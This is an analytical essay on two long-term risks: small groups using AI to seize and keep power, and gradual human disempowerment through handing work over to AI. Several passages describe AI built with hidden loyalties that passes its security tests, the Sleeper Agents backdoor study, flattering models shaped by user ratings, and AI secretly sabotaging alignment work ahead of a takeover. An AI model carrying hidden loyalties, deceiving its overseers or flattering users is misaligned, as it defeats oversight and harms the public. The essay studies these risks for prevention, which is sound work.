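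Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, raised the possibility of a culture hostile to openness and tolerance taking root permanently. There is very little evidence on how likely this is. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* (2022) asked readers to imagine 100 worlds that lose 90% of their people and then fully recover their technology. One respondent expected worse values in 50 of them and better values in 30. Another expected worse values in 69 and better values in one. Two guesses on a forum can't settle the question, but neither respondent thought that a world that recovered its technology would necessarily recover its values.

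A rebuilt society would also face many of the old dangers. Its people would know that nuclear weapons and advanced AI were possible, and might find instructions for building them in the libraries that had helped them recover. Some groups might reject these technologies, but Rodriguez doubts that every group would do so for centuries, because those that used technology would gain an advantage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industrial civilization has a 20% chance of permanent loss, a 30% chance of a collapse from which it recovers and a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety. If every rebuilt civilization faces the same odds, the eventual chance of permanent loss is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or about 29%. A rebuilt civilization might do better if people remembered what had gone wrong, but it might do worse, especially if whoever controlled the food and weapons in the first years after the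 collapse had used them to take power and keep it.

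## Seizure of power by a small group using AI

A small group could take and keep power without a prior collapse if AI could do the work that dictators have always needed other people to do. This would be misuse of AI rather than an AI takeover, so some humans would still be in control. Nearly everyone else would lose their say and might have no way to get it back.

### How AI could replace accomplices

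Nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. A coup requires officers to bring their troops, troops to follow orders, and officials to keep the country running afterward. Any of them can refuse or warn someone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organization Forethought, describes three ways in which advanced AI could make these people unnecessary.

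A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. He could do much of this openly by presenting it as modernization.

The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. A government or army might then rely on such a system for years without knowing whom it served.

A few people in a company or government could also have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which might be far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. They could use that advantage to build up enough power to stage a coup.

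Armies and ministries still need people to run them, so no ruler could do without those people today. Exclusive access to AI is closer to existing practice, and there is often a good reason for it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12, 2026. Limits like this can keep dangerous tools away from attackers, but they also leave fewer people able to match those who still have them.

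### Robots that pass their tests

In one of the report's scenarios, the leader of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself. He needs few accomplices if AI already does most of the company's research. The systems help design their successors and pass the loyalty on, so he doesn't have to tamper with each new model. The armed forces then adopt autonomous robots that run on the company's AI, perhaps in a hurry because a foreign rival is doing the same. The robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup for him.

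The forces backing a coup would not have to outnumber the rest of the army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces did not intervene.

People could prevent this coup fairly easily before the robots entered service. An auditor might find the hidden loyalty, or the army might buy from several independent suppliers so that no company's robots could overpower all the others. Davidson and colleagues recommend both measures. After the coup, finding the hidden loyalty would not help much, because people would face armed machines that obeyed one man.

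Some evidence suggests that a model can hide this kind of behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. However, recognizing a date is much easier than working out what would benefit a particular person in thousands of unfamiliar situations, so a useful secret loyalty would be harder to build and might leave more traces.

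### How dictatorships have ended

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied how authoritarian rulers lost power between 1946 and 2008. The table covers the 303 who left by irregular means, so it omits those who died naturally or stepped down under their country's rules. The last column describes what AI would need to do to keep a future ruler from losing power in the same way.

| How the ruler lost power | Number of rulers | What AI would have to do to prevent it |
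|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 (68%) | Replace the soldiers, police and officials who could turn on the ruler |
| Popular uprising | 32 (11%) | Control crowds without human police |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 (10%) | Free the ruler from needing the public's work and taxes |
| Assassination | 20 (7%) | Detect plots early, or pursue the ruler's aims after his death |
| Foreign intervention | 16 (5%) | Give the regime a secure defense against every rival |

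Rulers depend on subordinates who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. But enough people have to refuse. When a Chinese general declined to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing in 1989, his superiors replaced him and went ahead.

Removing a ruler often leaves the regime in place. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled a dataset of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They found that fewer than half of the changes of leader ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that ended were replaced by another autocracy.

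A dictator's death has also rarely ended the regime. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a new leader can have different goals. Mao Zedong's party stayed in power after he died in 1976, and within a few years his successors had reversed much of his economic policy.

Regimes led by a dominant party have lasted about a quarter of a century on average, and military regimes less than ten years. Hereditary monarchies have lasted longest, with a half-life of nearly 32 years. If the rate of collapse stayed constant, a regime with that half-life would have about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of lasting 1,000 years. Anyone who expects a permanent dictatorship therefore has to explain why it would differ from every past autocracy.

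### Which exits AI would close

The usual explanation is that a ruler with AI would no longer depend on other people. Insiders account for more than two thirds of the cases in the table, so a ruler who didn't need them would be safe from the most common danger. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak imagines a government whose data center full of AI tax agents would pursue its political opponents without leaking, blowing the whistle or resigning.

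Uprisings would become less effective even if the ruler never used violence. Protesters can win without defeating the police by refusing to work, because the ruler needs what they produce. If machines produced most of the wealth, a general strike would mainly hurt the strikers.

AI might also keep a ruler, or a close imitation of him, in power indefinitely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself, either uploads of his mind or AIs trained to imitate him closely. He argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. Nobody can copy a mind today, and copies of a man as ambitious and suspicious as Stalin might not trust each other. If AI led to treatments that stopped aging, a ruler could avoid this distrust by staying in power himself instead of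 relying on copies.

Other countries could still intervene unless the regime could defend itself against all of them. Relying on a single AI system would also create a new weakness. A dictator can survive the loss of any one of a thousand officers, but anyone who learned to change the system's instructions, such as an engineer, a foreign spy or a member of his own circle, could take all his power. That person would probably become the next dictator, so this weakness would threaten the ruler much more than it would help his subjects.

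Some ways of removing the regime would last longer than others. The regime would need human workers until robots could build and repair other robots, and some of those workers could still refuse to work.

### The argument that AI could preserve a regime's aims

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named this kind of stability, or lock-in, as one of the weakest parts of his case. His support for it included informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, but no detailed technical report.

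Riedel later wrote a fuller argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Its main steps are:

1. People can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans do, including the work of running and defending a state.
2. A digital mind can hold complicated aims. Written laws never cover every case, but an AGI that understood what the founders wanted could apply their wishes to situations they hadn't foreseen.
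3. Digital information can last without errors, because computers can keep many copies, compare them and repair any that change.
4. People can make AGI pursue the stored aims reliably, and can use the original version to check whether later ones have drifted.
5. An institution that began with most of the world's economic and military power could defend itself against rebels, rivals and natural disasters.

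Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it would be technically possible for such an institution to pursue almost any set of aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They do not claim that anyone will do it.

The claim about storage is the easiest to accept. Ten copies could be kept in separate places, with caretakers replacing every lost copy before the next year begins. If each copy has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20, and the chance of that happening at any time in a trillion years is about 1 in 100 million. The losses would not be independent if an enemy attacked every site at once, so in practice the copies are only as safe as the institution that guards them.

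Reliable obedience is much more doubtful. A permanent human dictatorship needs AI that does what its rulers want, which the people in *AI 2027* fail to build. Someone who expects alignment to remain unsolved should therefore worry less about immortal dictators and more about misaligned AI. The same coup could also end in either dictatorship or AI takeover. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it.

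The last step also makes a large assumption, that an institution starts with most of the world's power. The argument therefore covers how a world regime could keep power but leaves out how anyone would get it.

### How ten years in power could become permanent

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how rulers might begin with much less control. His example is a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for ten years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

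But leaders with a 90% chance of surviving each period will more likely than not fall within about 1,300 years, even though each period is twice as long as the last. They could expect to last only if their chance of falling kept shrinking, as it does for the hypothetical world regime whose risk of collapse halves every century. So the argument depends on whether rulers get better at holding power faster than new threats appear.

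MacAskill thinks a small group that seized power using AI might be able to keep it indefinitely. The rulers could design later generations, both AI systems and children, to approve of the regime, and would then have little need for surveillance or a secret police. They might also alter their own minds so that their convictions could never change. Scientific discoveries have often upset the balance of power, but this would stop once there was little left to discover. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid the floods, epidemics and blunders that have brought down earlier governments.

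His question is broader than whether people can recover. He counts an event as having persistent effects if it changes how good the future is likely to be for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, even if people remain free throughout. He suggests that the founders of the United States may have done this by writing liberal values into a constitution, if the country goes on to lead in AI and AGI comes to enforce institutions based on those values. A constitution enforced by AGI could protect elections and the right to amend it, which would leave people in control. They would lose control only if the enforcement also protected the rulers from removal.

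### What could go wrong for the rulers

Dictators often make bad decisions because their subordinates are afraid to contradict them. An AI adviser has no career to protect, so it might give a ruler better information than any minister would. But a ruler who punished unwelcome answers during training could easily teach it to flatter him.

The rulers would also have to decide what to preserve. Strict rules might require the AI to do something disastrous in unforeseen circumstances. Looser rules would let it adapt, but would leave the rulers less sure that it would keep to their aims. A small group would also have to decide whose orders the AI should follow when its members disagreed, and each member would have a reason to settle the matter before the others did. These problems make a perfectly stable regime less likely, but they don't make a free one much more likely, since another regime can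 take over the weapons of one that fails.

MacAskill accepts that a dictator could also change his mind later, by giving up power or reflecting seriously on his values. Chiang Ching-kuo, for example, who had inherited an authoritarian state in Taiwan from his father, lifted martial law in 1987 and allowed an opposition party to operate. But Chiang faced pressure at home and from the United States. MacAskill argues that a world dictator would never have to hear an opposing view, and that the people most likely to win such power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

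A long-lived ruler would have more time to change his mind and give up power. He would also have more time to make that impossible, by fixing his own beliefs or handing enforcement to an AI that he couldn't overrule. People would therefore have the best chance of persuading him early in his rule.

### From one country to the whole world

A coup would probably capture one country at first. Its people might be unable to free themselves, but other countries could still govern themselves, take in refugees and put pressure on the regime. Foreign armies removed Adolf Hitler, Pol Pot and Idi Amin. But outsiders don't always succeed, or even try. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, protected at first by foreign allies and more recently by its own nuclear weapons.

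A national dictatorship could become a worldwide one if its country was far ahead in AI. MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage, because more capable AI would speed up the next round of improvement. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output began doubling its output every year, while everyone else's doubled every 20 years. After six years it would have about 95% of the world's output. It could then buy cooperation or build an army that no coalition could match.

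A large economy would not be enough for the regime to conquer the world. A poor country with a few dozen nuclear weapons can still deter a rich one, so the regime would need a way to destroy or intercept those weapons before it could rule everyone. Rival governments might also see the danger and sabotage its data centers, steal its models or threaten war while they still could. Nuclear deterrence and these responses are the best reasons to doubt that one coup would decide the world's future, though some of the responses could start a war.

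Rival countries are much less likely to help restore freedom if they are dictatorships too. Rulers in several countries could use the same methods to seize power, and if no powerful country remained free, nobody would have both the means and the wish to help. MacAskill thinks countries might sign treaties that AGI would enforce on both sides, mainly to avoid war. Dictators could use such treaties to guarantee one another's rule. He also considers a future in which defending territory is so much easier than attacking it that borders never change. That would protect the remaining free countries, but it would also prevent them from liberating anyone else by force.

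In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is long enough to count as unrecoverable, and the aliens might not restore human self-government.

### What forecasters expect for today's democracies

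Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index currently classifies two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

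If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of those eight democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040, bringing the total to four or more. The median estimate for five or more is 5%. "Rapid" here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster expect the total to stay at about two. Comparing this forecast with the 25% doesn't show how much danger AI adds, because the forecast is a central expectation and the 25% is the chance of an unusually bad outcome.

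The index classifies countries as full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes or authoritarian regimes. Even a flawed democracy would have to fall two classes to become an authoritarian regime. Democracy Without Borders reports that the number of full and flawed democracies on this index rose from 77 to 80 in 2025, and that full democracies remained highly stable. But the V-Dem Institute (2026), which measures democracy differently, found democracy declining in nearly a quarter of the world's countries in 2025, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

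If each of the eight democracies had a 12% chance of turning authoritarian, independently of the others, the results would be close to the forecasts of 25% for losing at least two and 5% for losing three or more. But new tools for surveillance and repression would reach would-be autocrats in many countries at about the same time. If that made the countries more likely to turn authoritarian together, the chance of losing three or more would be higher than 5%, unless the chance of losing at least two was lower than 25%. Losing many together would make recovery harder, because fewer free countries would be left to help.

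The forecast includes democracies that decline through ordinary politics, so it is not an estimate of AI-enabled coups. It also stops in 2040 and does not show how many of those countries would become democratic again.

### Whether humanity has lost control

If a dictator and his circle ruled the world, humans would still be choosing its future, unlike after an AI takeover. The rulers would probably keep many people alive, if only because they would want company, admirers or subjects, and they could understand an appeal to pity or pride. They might also govern well. Whether their rule was an existential catastrophe would depend on what they did with their power.

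Whether a seizure of power is unrecoverable depends on everyone else's options. If several billion people can't challenge or remove their rulers, it makes little difference to them that the rulers are human rather than AI. Barak similarly would not call it a good future if AI or a small group of unelected people controlled humanity, even if everyone was well off.

A population that the regime had designed to be loyal is a harder case to judge. Its members would approve of their rulers and see no loss to reverse. But they could not withdraw that approval if the rulers changed course, so it would be strange to count it as control.

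A worldwide regime of this kind would leave many survivors, but it would resist their attempts to remove it, control nearly all armed force and production, and probably become more secure over time. A single captured country is much more likely to recover, as long as strong, free countries remain elsewhere. The uncertain cases are mostly those in which a regime leads in AI but has not yet used that lead to dominate its rivals. A leader who already held emergency powers after a disaster might reach that stage with less resistance.

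### Giving overseers their own AI

One way to keep a seizure of power recoverable would be to build AI that refuses to help with a coup, as soldiers sometimes have. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a section on avoiding harmful concentrations of power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* praises the intention, but Barak thinks that relying on a model's character is bound to fail.

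One reason he gives is that a model would need a lot of independence to stop a power grab, and he does not want AI to leak secrets on its own initiative, even though he thinks Edward Snowden's leaks improved civil liberties in the United States. Another is that a model in a classified facility may have no information about what its work is for, whereas a human employee can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbor. The third is that armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules, so there will be pressure to give them versions that refuse less.

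These arguments are stronger against AI that leaks secrets than against AI that refuses orders. An AI needs less independence to refuse to fire on a parliament than to decide which secrets the public should know. Someone could agree with Barak about leaks and still want military AI to refuse plainly illegal orders, although a ruler who controlled the AI's training could remove that restriction.

Barak would put more effort into oversight. He points out that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may be unable to check a government that uses AI to act faster. They need strong models of their own, and so do the press and ordinary citizens. AI could be unusually good at inspecting government, because officials could not hide wrongdoing by producing more documents than it could read. It could also examine secret records that outsiders may not see,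 since its operators could erase its memory afterward.

Inspectors can only report what they find, so oversight depends on someone else having the power to act. It would therefore be most useful before a coup, while courts could still stop a purchase and voters could still remove a leader. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to share their strongest systems with several independent groups, so that no single group is far ahead of everyone who might oppose it.

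Wider access would also help some people who want to do harm, including those looking for help with a pathogen. Barak accepts narrow restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. For instance, a model that refuses questions about making viruses could still help a parliamentary committee search a ministry's records for illegal orders.

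## Gradual disempowerment

In gradual disempowerment, humanity loses control of its future through many small handovers to AI, most of them voluntary and sensible at the time. For example, a company replaces its accountants with AI, a ministry lets AI draft its regulations, and an army buys drones that need no pilots. Humanity could lose control this way without anyone seizing it or planning to, even if the AI systems do exactly what their users ask.

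Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and published a version, *Position* (2025), at a leading machine learning conference later that year. They assume that AI keeps improving until it can do nearly everything better or more cheaply than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while employers and armies still needed people, the handovers to AI would probably stop too.

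### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve human interests partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people to work, think and cooperate. A government that let its workers starve would soon have no tax revenue and no army, so even a cruel one has to keep most of them alive and productive. This protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it, but it would disappear if AI could do the work.

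The economist Tyler Cowen responded by asking when humans were ever in control. Nobody steers civilization as a whole, and wars and depressions happen although almost nobody wants them. But the argument depends only on a weaker kind of control. People have often been able to stop cooperating with institutions that failed them badly enough, and to replace them.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, considers liberal democracy a historical "aberration", according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Duvenaud thinks it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. History only partly supports this. Several countries that relied heavily on women's work during the First World War gave women the vote during or soon after it. But India adopted universal suffrage soon after independence, when most Indians could not read, so states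 have also extended rights for other reasons.

### The economy

A firm that kept its human staff on principle would have higher costs than rivals that used AI and would lose customers to them. Investors might turn away from human workers even earlier. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that they would ask why they should invest in workers who were going to be less competitive than machines. Students might decide for the same reason not to spend ten years training as surgeons. Society could then lose skills before AI had fully replaced them, and it might take a generation to get them back.

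Economists disagree about whether human labor would lose its value. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes a model in which automation lowers wages by replacing workers, unless it also creates enough complex new tasks for people to do. So far there have been enough new tasks. Farming once employed most people and now employs very few in rich countries, yet most adults there have jobs. AI could break this pattern if it learned the new tasks as quickly as people did. If AI could do an hour of someone's work for $1, few employers would pay a person much more than that, however rich the economy had become. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, whose work the article cites, warn that wages could fall steeply if machines became near-perfect substitutes for human thinking.

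Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human nurse, teacher or priest. These jobs would provide an income but little political leverage, since a government could endure a strike by priests much longer than one by power engineers. So people could lose influence even if the economists who expect work to survive are right.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, makes a different objection, that humanity as a whole would keep its economic power even after wages disappeared. People own the companies, land and machines, and by default they would still own them. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. A small fraction of people might still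 become enormously powerful.

Duvenaud compares people in this position to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth. The comparison works better for someone whose wealth is a house than for someone with shares in an AI company, who would own part of the new source. But shares only give people control if they can direct what they own. If companies run entirely by AI earned more than companies whose owners intervened, shareholders would have good reason to stop intervening. Eventually they might not understand the business well enough to resume.

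AI systems might also own property. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons in 2030 and humans then become a minority of consumers and, later, of voters. Governments could block this route fairly easily by refusing to grant robots legal personhood.

### Culture

Culture has always depended on people to make it and pass it on, which has limited how harmful it could become. A belief that led its followers to stop working or feeding themselves would tend to die out with them. If machines did the work, a society could keep functioning while its members adopted ideas that left them helpless. AI might also write most of the news and entertainment, and be many people's closest adviser or companion. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* criticizes much of the paper but accepts that this change would make cultural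 evolution more dangerous.

According to the notes, people would still have some protection as long as they have money, because they would remain the audience. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. This might work, but people don't always prefer what is good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion, so training a model to earn high ratings could make the problem worse.

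These conversations can't show whether society as a whole is losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* suggests one way they could be connected to such a loss. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the AI led those teams to produce things people wouldn't have chosen by themselves. Increasingly, important work would then reflect values that few people held.

### The state

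*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, compares a state financed by AI to one financed by oil. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. The paper's examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, though it wrongly claims that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens free health care and employs many of them, but they can't vote out the king. People in a state financed by AI might similarly be comfortable and powerless.

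Norway suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable. It was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. But most working-age Norwegians have jobs and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people's labor.

A state also needs people to staff its offices and fight its wars. Officials could keep their formal authority while relying on AI to draft laws, explain them and carry them out. A military commander might at first approve every target, later only every mission, and eventually only the general aims of a campaign. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that such small reductions in control might go unnoticed until people had given up their authority.

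### How one loss weakens the others

People might try to use their remaining influence in one area to protect another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to resist, and these companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeeded, they would replace more workers and have more money to spend. People without wages would have less to give to unions, newspapers and political parties, and the government could use AI to influence what they believed.

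Politicians may also have reasons to ignore the problem. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policy as one cause of the decline. A minister facing an election in two years has reason to welcome the revenue from a new data center and leave a successor to deal with any loss of public influence.

These connections could also work in people's favor. A strong union can win a law that protects jobs, and the people who keep those jobs can continue to fund the union. So a society that acted while it was still strong in one area might be able to rebuild its influence in the others.

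### A state that stops needing its taxpayers

A hypothetical democracy illustrates how citizens might lose their leverage. It raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's pay, which is a little higher than usual, since taxes on income and social contributions raise about half of all tax revenue in rich countries. Over a few decades, AI companies become the main taxpayers. All the figures in the table are invented, and the rest of the revenue comes from other sources.

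| Stage | From taxes on pay | From taxes on AI companies | Levers that citizens still hold | Levers that have gone or nearly gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI assists workers | 60% | 5% | Votes, strikes, spending, refusal to serve | None |
| 2. AI replaces many office workers | 40% | 30% | Votes, spending, refusal to serve, strikes in essential services | Strikes by office workers |
| 3. AI runs most of the economy and administration | 10% | 80% | Votes, some spending | Most strikes, refusal to serve |
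| 4. The state depends on AI companies | 1% | 95% | Votes, in law | Strikes, spending, refusal to serve |

Suppose voters want strict limits on AI that would cost the government 20% of its revenue. In the first stage, a general strike would cost it at least 60%, so accepting the limits would be cheaper. In the second stage, the strike would still cost 40%. By the third stage, it would cost only about 10%, and a government that cared only about money would wait for the strikers to give up. Real governments care about other things too, but citizens would rely on the government's goodwill much more than before.

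By the third stage, most citizens also live on government payments. They can still boycott companies that sell to households, but not those that sell mainly to other companies. The government could also cut the payments. Few soldiers or officials are human, so an order reaches few people who could refuse it.

Elections might survive all four stages because nobody needs to abolish them. In the fourth stage, voters could elect a parliament that wanted to limit AI. But the companies that provide 95% of the state's revenue could threaten to leave the country, and the state would have almost no human officials to enforce a new law or run essential services in the meantime.

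*Position* (2026) recommends that governments introduce a "token tax" on AI before they lose their incentive to help citizens. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process.) The timing makes sense because voters could still insist on the tax in the second stage. But if the money went into the general budget, the tax would make the state more dependent on AI companies. The tax would protect citizens better if they received the money directly and the law made these payments hard to stop, although a government that no longer needed its citizens might eventually change the law.

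### When the process becomes irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss as "effectively irreversible". One reason is that a country that gave work and decisions back to people might become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so many countries would have to reverse course together. By then, citizens would have lost most of their power to demand this, and AI would have given governments and companies new ways to influence public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

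Skills and institutions would also decay. A ministry that replaced its accountants with AI last year can rehire them, but after thirty years they have retired, nobody has trained their successors, and the accounts may be too complex for any person to check.

After gradual disempowerment, many companies and officials would benefit from the new arrangements, and their AI systems would help them defend those arrangements. People might not face a single opponent planning to keep them powerless, as they would after a takeover by misaligned AI, so they might be able to divide the opposition. But it would be harder to defeat all at once, because there would be no central system to switch off.

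In the example, the last good chance to reverse the process comes late in the second stage, while citizens can still back up a vote with strikes and refusal to serve. This chance would be hard to recognize at the time because the government would be richer than ever, elections would be free, and most of the handovers so far would have worked well. Some later chances might remain, such as a dispute among the AI companies or a government that chose to give power back, but citizens could no longer bring them about.

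The order in which people hand over functions to AI matters more than how many they hand over. A society that relied on AI for medicine, farming and entertainment could still take those functions back if people controlled the police, the power grid and communications. If it had handed over those three first, it might be unable to take back anything else.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to look for thresholds beyond which human influence is in serious danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests tracking military systems and using forecasting methods to detect a decline early. Governments could also test their dependence on AI by checking whether each ministry can do its essential work for a week without it.

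### Whether voters would act in time

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak argues that a permanent economic underclass could not last in a country that remained democratic. He notes that neither major American party has many principled believers in completely free markets, and that voters on both sides fear or dislike AI. If AI caused most voters economic pain, the government would have to respond. Barak also notes that many economists doubt such an underclass would form at all.

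Barak's argument is convincing about poverty but less so about control. Voters notice when they lose their jobs, but if generous payments replaced their wages, they might not notice that their votes were having less and less effect. The argument also depends on democracy surviving, and he thinks AI could weaken the checks that protect it.

*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, an Alignment Forum comment, questions whether politicians would act even if they understood the danger. They have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades, and their response is still insufficient. In discussing a pause on AI, Barak similarly notes that governments reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change. He worries that AI may be more like climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not".

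*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the slow pace is a reason for optimism, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and will have more powerful AI to help them solve it. It concludes that most of the work can wait. That would be true in the first stage of the example and probably in the second, but anyone who plans to wait needs a way to tell when the second stage is about to end.

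### Whether loyal AI would prevent it

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that people are unlikely to lose power this way if AI is truthful and loyal to its users. Only a few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. Their AI advisers would warn them that they were about to lose control, and could help them negotiate an agreement to prevent it. Each leader would have a reason to keep the agreement because they would deal with each other repeatedly. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

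Ryan Greenblatt has argued that AI systems loyal to a person or organization would at some point start working on the problem for them. One of the paper's authors replied that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. He was not certain, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time.

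He gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a deal that humans had missed. They might also compete to make threats they could not take back, and states with weaker diplomats might reject a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

Companies would probably find it easier to coordinate their AI systems than citizens would. A company can give all its systems the same goal and let them share information, while a million citizens' assistants would each have different instructions. People have overcome this problem by forming unions and political parties, and AI could make that easier.

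An agreement among a few dozen leaders seems achievable, but it would mainly protect their power. Everyone else would be in much the same position as after a deliberate seizure of power. An agreement that protected ordinary people's influence would need to include many more parties, some of whom would gain by breaking it.

The notes describe one version of gradual disempowerment that their author finds somewhat plausible. In it, AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully truthful. About 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who want honest AI can still buy it, but they start fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. The author mainly doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long. Millions of very capable AI systems would be working on alignment, so they might solve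 it within a few years. If they failed, it might be because they were secretly sabotaging the work, in which case the greater danger would be a takeover.

### Handing over tasks and handing over authority

People can let AI do nearly all the work, and even make most of the decisions, without losing control. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a patient under anesthetic has no control over the surgeon, but the patient chose the operation and can go to a different surgeon next time.

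A surgeon's patient keeps control because there are other surgeons and because someone can tell whether the operation worked. If a judge accepts 99% of an AI's recommendations, that figure doesn't show who is in charge, because the judge may agree with good advice or may no longer understand the cases well enough to disagree. The other 1% of cases would be more informative, including whether anyone carried out the judge's decisions.

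Sienicki and Sienicki agree that automation and dependence on AI do not by themselves make disempowerment permanent, because people might still have realistic ways to regain their influence. This is a fair limit on the argument, but it doesn't settle how anyone would know those ways still worked if nobody had used them for decades.

Some alignment researchers hope to build "corrigible" AI, which would always let people correct it. One commenter compares such an AI to a prosthetic leg, which extends what its owner can do, and an independent AI agent to someone who carries you around. The commenter admits that this research is still at the conceptual stage. If it succeeded, people could delegate tasks to AI with much less risk of giving up authority, provided that companies and governments chose corrigible AI even when a more independent one earned them more.

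### Permanent loss without extinction

Humans could lose power permanently without anyone dying, as in a takeover that spares people's lives. Matthew Barnett, in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could still be good from an impartial point of view. He noted that the aristocracy also lost influence through economic growth, and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats' descendants became citizens with the same rights as everyone else, and people who lost their influence to AI might not.

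Kulveit and colleagues think that extinction could plausibly follow without anyone intending it, because people need a lot of land, energy and food. The author who described the AI diplomats imagines monkeys whose forest lies beside a growing human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, who can't earn as much as people who work for themselves. Companies keep offering more for the land, and the government keeps taxing it. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent.

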